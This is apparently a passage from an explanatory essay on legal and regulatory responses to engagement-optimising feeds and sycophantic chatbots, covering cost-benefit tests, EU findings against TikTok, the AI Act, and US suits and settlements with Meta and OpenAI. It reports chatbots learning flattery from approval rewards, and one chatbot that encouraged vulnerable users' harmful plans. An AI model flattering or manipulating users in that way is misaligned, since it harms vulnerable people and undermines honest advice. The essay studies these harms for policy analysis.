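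Any replacement objective is also a proxy, and people will game it. Twitter users have reported and blocked accounts strategically to advance a cause, and some platforms now limit how much such signals count. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a platform can also game a proxy by trying out survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a change it already wanted.

Chatbot rewards have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* tested a way to cancel reward models' agreement bias, which helped significantly in 12 of 20 comparisons and made results significantly worse in one. An imperfect alternative can still be reasonable, since the legal test is whether it is safer than the original, but an expert would have to test it on the company's own system.

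Some users may prefer the product they have. For the TechRadar article *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, Caddy (2026) spoke to people who enjoy being flattered by a chatbot. One told her, "I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits". An adult who knows the praise is automatic and likes it anyway loses something real if the company takes it away. This supports offering flattery as an option more than making it the default, and the argument is weak when the user is a child or doesn't realise what the chatbot is doing.

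### Weighing injuries against cost

Suppose a safer ranking objective would prevent 100 serious injuries a year, a court values each injury at $5 million, and the change would cost the company $200 million a year in lost revenue. The benefit would be $500 million a year, which exceeds the cost, so the old objective fails a risk-utility test. If the new objective would prevent only 30 injuries a year, the benefit would be $150 million and the old objective would pass. The result changes at 40 injuries a year, where the benefit equals the cost.

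The answer therefore depends on the causal estimate, the number the parties know least about. The company can measure lost revenue in an ordinary A/B test, but injuries this rare are much harder to measure that way. Suppose the app has 10 million teenage users and 1,000 of them suffer such an injury each year. Preventing 100 of those injuries would cut the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 0.9 in 10,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a year-long experiment would need about 15 million teenagers in each group, which is more than the app has. To detect a reduction of 30 injuries, it would need more than 170 million in each group.

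Experts would have to work from something more common, such as use after midnight, and estimate how many injuries result from it. Two honest experts could easily arrive at 100 injuries and 30. Research on average effects would help them little, because ranking changes have typically moved measures of wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, and an average effect that small is consistent with either estimate.

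If the evidence is evenly balanced on whether the true number is above or below 40, the burden of proof decides the case. The company would lose under California's risk-benefit test, and the claimant would lose in a state that requires claimants to prove that the alternative was better overall.

The cost is also uncertain. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue that assumed a permanent loss of 0.5 per cent would put the cost at $200 million a year. If use recovered after three months, as it did at YouTube, the loss would be about $50 million. Preventing 10 injuries would justify that, so even the expert who estimated 30 would favour the new objective.

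Lost revenue is also a crude measure of what users lose. If a teenager puts the phone down at eleven instead of two, the company loses advertising revenue from three hours that the teenager now spends asleep. A court that counted all of that revenue as a benefit of the old design would be counting money made from the alleged harm in the company's favor. But revenue also leaves out the enjoyment of people who liked the old feed and were never in danger from it.

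### Was the objective at fault, or a missing safeguard?

A company may argue that it could have prevented the injuries by adding a safeguard, without changing the objective. For a feed, the safeguard might be a block on use at night. For a chatbot, it might be a better system prompt or a program that detects a crisis and hands the user over to a person.

To test this, suppose that in the invented case a safeguard costing $20 million a year would prevent 80 of the injuries, most of which the new objective would also prevent.

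| Change to the product | Injuries prevented | Value | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objective | 100 | $500m | $200m | $300m |
| Old objective with safeguard | 80 | $400m | $20m | $380m |
| Both | 110 | $550m | $220m | $330m |

The safeguard alone is the best of the three. Adding the new objective to it would cost $200 million and prevent only 30 more injuries, worth $150 million, so it is more natural to call the missing safeguard the defect. If the safeguard prevented only 20 injuries and the total for both stayed at 110, the new objective would prevent another 90, worth $450 million, and the existing objective would be a defect even in a product that had the safeguard.

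As a defence, though, the argument is awkward for a company that never installed the safeguard, because it amounts to admitting that a cheap precaution was available and the company left it out. The claimant can plead both faults and let the company argue about which was worse. The argument is much stronger for a company that had the safeguard all along, because the claimant must then show that the alternative objective would improve on a product that already includes it. Blaming the objective may therefore become harder as companies add protections. By September 2026 OpenAI was encouraging teenagers to take breaks during long sessions and combining warning signs from separate conversations, as well as training the model itself to discourage emotional reliance in under-18s.

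Safeguards against sycophancy can work well in tests without a new training objective. Bhalla and Gligorić had models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and sycophancy dropped to nearly zero in all six models, which still responded to genuine evidence. Telling a model not to be sycophantic worked less well and sometimes backfired. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, passed on the user's stated opinion. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact.

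But when the user gave no opinion and only asked "Are you sure?", Chen and colleagues found that a different set of heads made the model abandon its correct answer. A safeguard aimed at the pressure of a stated opinion could therefore miss the pressure of a simple challenge. By contrast, Mohsin and Fox's new reward also reduced a kind of sycophancy that its training had not covered. OpenAI also says that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's replies less than further training does. So a claimant's case against the objective itself is strongest when the harm came from a behaviour that the company's safeguards were not built to catch.

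A safeguard that users must switch on is even weaker, because few people do. According to a 2021 Meta document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72 per cent of people hid the "like" counts on posts when they had to opt in, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default.

The line between adding a safeguard and changing the objective isn't always clear. OpenAI's sycophancy score is meant as a safeguard but works as a term in the reward, and X's large negative weight on reported posts works the same way in a feed. The label matters little for a design-defect claim if the claimant can say exactly what the company should have added and what it would have prevented. It matters more under Section 230, because the 2023 federal ruling allowed claims over missing time-limit tools but barred the claim over engagement-maximising algorithms. A claimant in that court who could describe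 the same fix either way should therefore call it a safeguard, though it would be better still to choose a fix that doesn't change the order of the posts.

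## How regulators can act on an objective, and what they can order

An objective can harm many people without any one of them being able to prove it. In the earlier hypothetical example, an app's choice of objective caused only 50 of the 250 cases of depression among every 1,000 users, so each depressed user would probably lose in court. If the app has a million users, that choice causes 50,000 cases, and a regulator who can prove the total doesn't have to identify which users were harmed.

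Regulators can often succeed without proving that an objective has already caused harm. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice that is likely to cause substantial injury if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it. A deception case depends on what a company told the public. But a regulator that wins by proving something other than a fault in the objective may then have little power to change the objective.

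### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Several of them bear on a ranking objective:

- Under Articles 34 and 35, a company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, including foreseeable harm to mental well-being, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. The assessment has to cover the design of its recommender systems.
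- Article 27 requires it to explain the main parameters of its recommender systems and why some count for more than others.
- Article 38 requires it to offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling the user.
- Article 40 gives regulators, and researchers whom a national authority has approved, access to data for studying systemic risks.

Article 27 doesn't require numbers, so a company could explain that comments count for more than clicks without revealing that they count five times as much. Article 40 may be more useful to someone investigating an objective, because the Commission's 2025 rules list A/B test results as an example of data researchers can request.

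The feed without profiling offers limited protection, because it could still maximise engagement by showing everyone whatever keeps the average user watching longest. Users also have to choose it and keep it. Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed, so in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom.

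### The Commission's findings on TikTok

In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission thought infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos. The Commission was also concerned about autoplay and TikTok's highly personalised recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them.

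On 6 November the Commission issued further preliminary findings, this time about the recommender itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. In the press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission objects that the system treats repeated watching or liking as "positive signs of interest". Someone with an eating disorder who cannot stop watching weight-loss videos therefore receives more of them.

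This is very close to treating the objective as the fault. The Commission complains that interaction, used as a proxy for interest, fails for the people most at risk. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that an official told journalists the investigation was "addressing a business model". Officials described the findings as the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender and, as far as they knew, the first such enforcement action in the world.

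The Commission alleges that TikTok failed to assess adequately how its recommender might create these risks, and then failed to take effective measures against them, according to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026). It does not allege that ranking for engagement is itself the breach. TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, according to Martin, which makes it harder for the company to call them unforeseeable. In principle, TikTok could keep an engagement objective and comply by adding an effective limit on repetition. But the Commission's proposed fixes would change how the algorithm prioritises recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026).

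The "Not Interested" button sharply reduced repetition in Kaplan and colleagues' tests, so TikTok can argue that users are able to limit it themselves. But a distressed teenager is unlikely to use the button as persistently as a test account does.

Both sets of findings are preliminary. TikTok may examine the evidence and reply. The Commission can then accept binding commitments or issue a final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Commitments can apply directly to engagement incentives. In August 2024 TikTok agreed to permanently withdraw from the EU a TikTok Lite programme that gave people points for watching and liking videos.

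The Commission opened a similar case against Meta in May 2024, over addictive behaviour and rabbit-hole effects among children on Facebook and Instagram. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had both made it too hard for researchers to get public data. Without that data, outsiders can do little to check a company's assessment of its risks.

### Manipulation under the AI Act

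The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The ban has applied since February 2025. It might seem the natural weapon against a sycophantic chatbot, but it demands much more proof than the DSA. Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to show that:

1. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
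2. their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. people consequently take decisions they would not otherwise have taken;
4. those decisions cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

The Commission's guidelines accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques during training without its maker intending it, so the word "purposefully" may not rule out a claim about flattery that nobody planned. The guidelines do not bind courts. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned in this way to encourage vulnerable users' harmful plans.

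The later steps are harder. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels help with the second step, but they did not measure significant harm. The third step also requires the regulator to say what people would have decided had the chatbot not manipulated them. Likely harm is enough, so the regulator does not have to find an injured person.

A related provision, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator need not show a manipulative technique but must still show distorted behaviour and likely significant harm. The provision would cover a child but might not cover a lonely adult in good health.

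### The states' case against Meta

In the United States, 29 state attorneys general sued Meta, alleging unfair practices, deception and violations of children's privacy. Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who also handles the private federal cases, applied Section 230 to the states' claims much as she had to private ones. By the time the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* on 29 June 2026, the unfairness claims could rest on only three groups of features: filters that alter people's appearance, tools for restricting time, and Instagram's multiple accounts. The states therefore could not attack the ranking objective as an unfair practice.

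The states could still accuse Meta of misleading people about it. In 2021 a senator asked Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, whether the company's business model was to keep more people engaged for longer. She replied that this was "not actually how we build our products". But the states had internal documents, including company goals calling for a 12 per cent increase in time spent, and an employee's testimony that "the whole News Feed system is aimed at engagement". The judge held that a jury could find Meta's denials misleading if it decided that Meta had designed its platforms to be addictive.

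A deception claim avoids much of the difficulty of proving an objective defective. The states did not have to propose better weights or show how a different feed would have affected a particular child. Section 230 is also less of an obstacle, because the statements at issue are Meta's own. Dates still matter, since a goal that Meta had dropped before 2021 would not make Davis's answer false. A company can also cure the deception by admitting that it maximises time spent, without changing its feed. Massachusetts, in a separate case, challenged Instagram's design more directly because its highest court read Section 230 more narrowly.

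For the unfairness claims, the states still needed evidence that Meta's design harmed teenagers by causing compulsive use, and the judge found enough for a trial. They also wanted Meta to give up its profits. Their expert, Carl Saba, calculated Meta's advertising profits from people who, as teenagers, had averaged more than half an hour a day on its platforms, and repeated the calculation for higher thresholds up to five hours. Meta objected that these people might have used the apps anyway. The objection is serious because it concerns how much they would have used the apps without the alleged wrongdoing, but the judge left it for trial.

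### New Mexico's verdict and the order that followed

New Mexico sued Meta in state court. A jury found that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused and returned a $375 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then considered what Meta should have to change, and on 6 August 2026 he ruled that the company was a public nuisance (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as public health.

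He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment, after finding that its platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in the mental health crisis among the state's young people. Because this finding was about a population, he did not have to decide whether Instagram had made any particular teenager ill.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had also asked for changes to Meta's recommendation systems. The judge refused because ordering them could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). He did order Meta to adopt better methods of detecting children under 13 and an easier way to report them, among other measures. These measures will last five years (Sinkewicz, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*, 2026).

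Judge Biedscheid likened Meta's platforms to factories, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). A court that finds a factory polluting a river can make it change how it operates. Here the judge made Meta pay to remedy the harm but did not order it to change its ranking. Meta said it would appeal.

### The August settlement

The federal trial of the states' claims opened on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). About $5 billion of the $17.1 billion depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on comparable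 obligations (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026).

Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered the settlement as a binding judgment the same day. Meta has six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so they are due by late February 2027.

Bansal and Hendrix describe only one term that directly affects ranking, which requires Meta to let teenagers switch to a chronological feed that is not personalised. In the 2020 election experiment, adults with such a feed spent much less time on the apps, so the option could matter to a teenager who uses it. But few people turn on settings of this kind.

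The other terms mostly limit how long users are exposed to the objective. Teenagers will generally be limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m. For the hypothetical teenager who spent three hours a night on an app, a two-hour cap would have saved one hour, while replacing the engagement ranking with date order would have saved an hour and a half. But a cap is much easier to check, and it works whatever the ranking formula contains.

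Within those two hours, Meta may still show each teenager whatever they find hardest to stop viewing. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law criticised the settlement for relying on parents instead of confronting "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving". Jennifer King of Stanford pointed out that it does not address infinite scroll. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) calls for more action on the underlying data practices and notes that thousands of private suits continue.

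If Meta's rivals accept equivalent duties, whether by settlement, by law or voluntarily, Meta must tighten the daily cap and lengthen the night-time block. This condition addresses a real concern, because a teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can open TikTok instead. It also gives Meta a reason to want stricter rules for its competitors. Within hours of settling, Meta published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt them.

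### The states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as deception, because OpenAI allegedly made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating users to raise engagement and build dependency.

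Sycophancy alone is weak evidence of that motive, because a reward for thumbs-up ratings can produce it whether or not anyone at the company wants people to depend on the model. The states would have a stronger case with evidence like TikTok's internal limit on how far screen-time tools could reduce use. Evidence of an OpenAI target for return visits, or of a launch decision in which managers knowingly accepted more flattery to keep users, would be nearly as strong.

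The states don't need such proof for the deception charge. Without retraining any models, they can compare OpenAI's admission that its release tests did not track sycophancy with whatever it was telling parents about safety at the time. They will have to argue the charge in nine state courts, alongside the private suits in California, and the courts may well disagree.

### Laws on addictive feeds and companion chatbots

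A legislature could avoid these indirect routes by regulating the objective itself. New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024), which prohibits "addictive feeds" for under-18s unless a parent consents, defines those feeds by the information they use rather than by their objective. A feed counts as addictive if it recommends or prioritises users' posts based on information associated with the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow.

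That definition can exclude a feed with a harmful objective and include one with a better objective. Suppose a company ranks the two posts with a weight of 5 on comments, but uses the average user's predicted behaviour instead of this teenager's. The feed is lawful, although it still favours whatever provokes people. If the company instead predicts what this teenager would call "worth my time" and ranks by that alone, the feed is "addictive". The rule is easy to enforce, because an investigator only has to find out whether personal data affects the order of posts. It would also stop a feed from learning that a particular child lingers on weight-loss videos. The Act takes effect 180 days after the attorney general finalises its rules, which she proposed in September 2025.

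California's equivalent, Senate Bill 976 (2024), uses much the same definition. Until 2027, it covers only users whom a company actually knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027, companies must reasonably determine that a user is an adult before showing them an addictive feed without a parent's consent. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged the law under the First Amendment. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block the rule on feeds, partly because whether an algorithm expresses anything depends on how it works. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenges.

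The court blocked a requirement to hide "like" counts from minors by default, but Meta agreed to that change in its settlement eleven months later. A company can agree to terms that a state might be unable to impose, so the attorneys general could also have bargained over ranking weights.

California has twice come close to naming the objective in law for chatbots, but has not done so. Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal users and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break, and it lets injured people sue. An earlier draft would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging increased engagement, but legislators removed this before passing the bill.

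Assembly Bill 1064 would have gone further by barring companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of putting validation of the child's beliefs above factual accuracy or the child's safety, or of optimising engagement at the expense of its safeguards. That is almost a statutory definition of a defective training objective. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, fearing that its broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on children using these products. His concern was reasonable, because "foreseeably capable" is a hard standard for any language model to meet. A narrower bill could have made companies liable for what they rewarded in training rather than for everything their chatbots might do.

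Washington state's House Bill 2225 (2026) focuses on behaviour. It requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, such as excessive praise meant to prolong use. An investigator could look for excessive praise in transcripts, but would need internal records to prove that it was meant to prolong use.

### What a regulator can order, and how a company could evade it

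The most direct remedy is to order a company to change the weights in its feed's ranking formula. The order should set the ratio between the weights, because only the ratio affects the ranking. If the order only caps the weight on comments at 2.5, a company that uses 1 for clicks and 5 for comments can halve both and keep every post in the same place. The regulator should check the change by ranking a sample of saved posts under the old and new formulas and counting how many move.

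A regulator could instead ban a signal altogether. Suppose it forbids the use of predicted comments in the two-post example. The company could start predicting whether the user will open the comments, and give that a weight of 2:

| | Click | Comment | Opens the comments | Old score: click + 5 × comment | New score: click + 2 × opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
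| Post B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The banned signal is gone, but both scores are unchanged. Real substitutes would rarely match so exactly, but a large platform has many signals to choose from. To catch such substitutions, a regulator would have to require notice of new signals and test whether they reproduce the old ranking. A ban on every signal that correlates with comments would go too far, since people also comment on posts they value.

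For a chatbot, the corresponding order is to retrain the model without the reward for user approval. The regulator could inspect the training records to confirm that the company had removed the thumbs-up signal. But the company might replace it with a reward for longer conversations, or with a reward model fitted to old thumbs-up ratings. It might also fine-tune the new model on example answers from the old one, which could pass on the flattery without any reward for approval.

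Regulators therefore have to combine inspection with tests of behaviour that the company has not seen in advance. Some tests should include background information suggesting that the user is vulnerable, because the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment gave sensible advice to nearly everyone else. Regulators should also check whether the new model contradicts users who are right, since a company could pass a sycophancy test by making its chatbot disagree more often.

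Ordering a company to delete a model is more drastic, but it has some precedent. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos without proper consent. That order concerned the misuse of data, as did a similar one the next year against the company formerly called Weight Watchers. The same remedy was a possibility in the states' suit against Meta, because the states alleged that Meta had used data from children under 13 to train its models.

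Deleting a model is a poor remedy for a bad objective. A company that keeps its reward model and training prompts can train a very similar chatbot, and it may hardly need to if it has already trained a successor on the old model's replies. A company that runs a feed could rebuild the deleted prediction models from its logs and combine their predictions using the same weights. To be effective, a deletion order would also have to cover the reward model, saved checkpoints and any models trained on the deleted model's output. Even then, a regulator can search the company's servers and take sworn statements but can't prove that no copy survives.

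All these remedies depend on years of monitoring, and Meta's settlement provides for an independent auditor. The auditor will have access to staff, systems, raw data and internal communications, and can report directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

An auditor who checks only that each tool exists will miss the most likely form of evasion, which is to offer tools that don't work. One internal document cited in the June order suggested that earlier tools such as "Take a Break" had served as "proof points" but had not effectively reduced the behaviour they targeted. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director, wants companies to be required to achieve results, with independent measurement of the harm young people experience. But any such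 measure can become another proxy. If the target is use after midnight, a company could meet it by making the feed more compelling at 11 p.m., and teenagers might lose as much sleep as before. The auditor would do better to track several outcomes, including some that Meta does not know are being tracked, and to compare teenagers on the default feed with others whom Meta has randomly assigned to a different one.

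Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents could not judge the platforms' safety for themselves.
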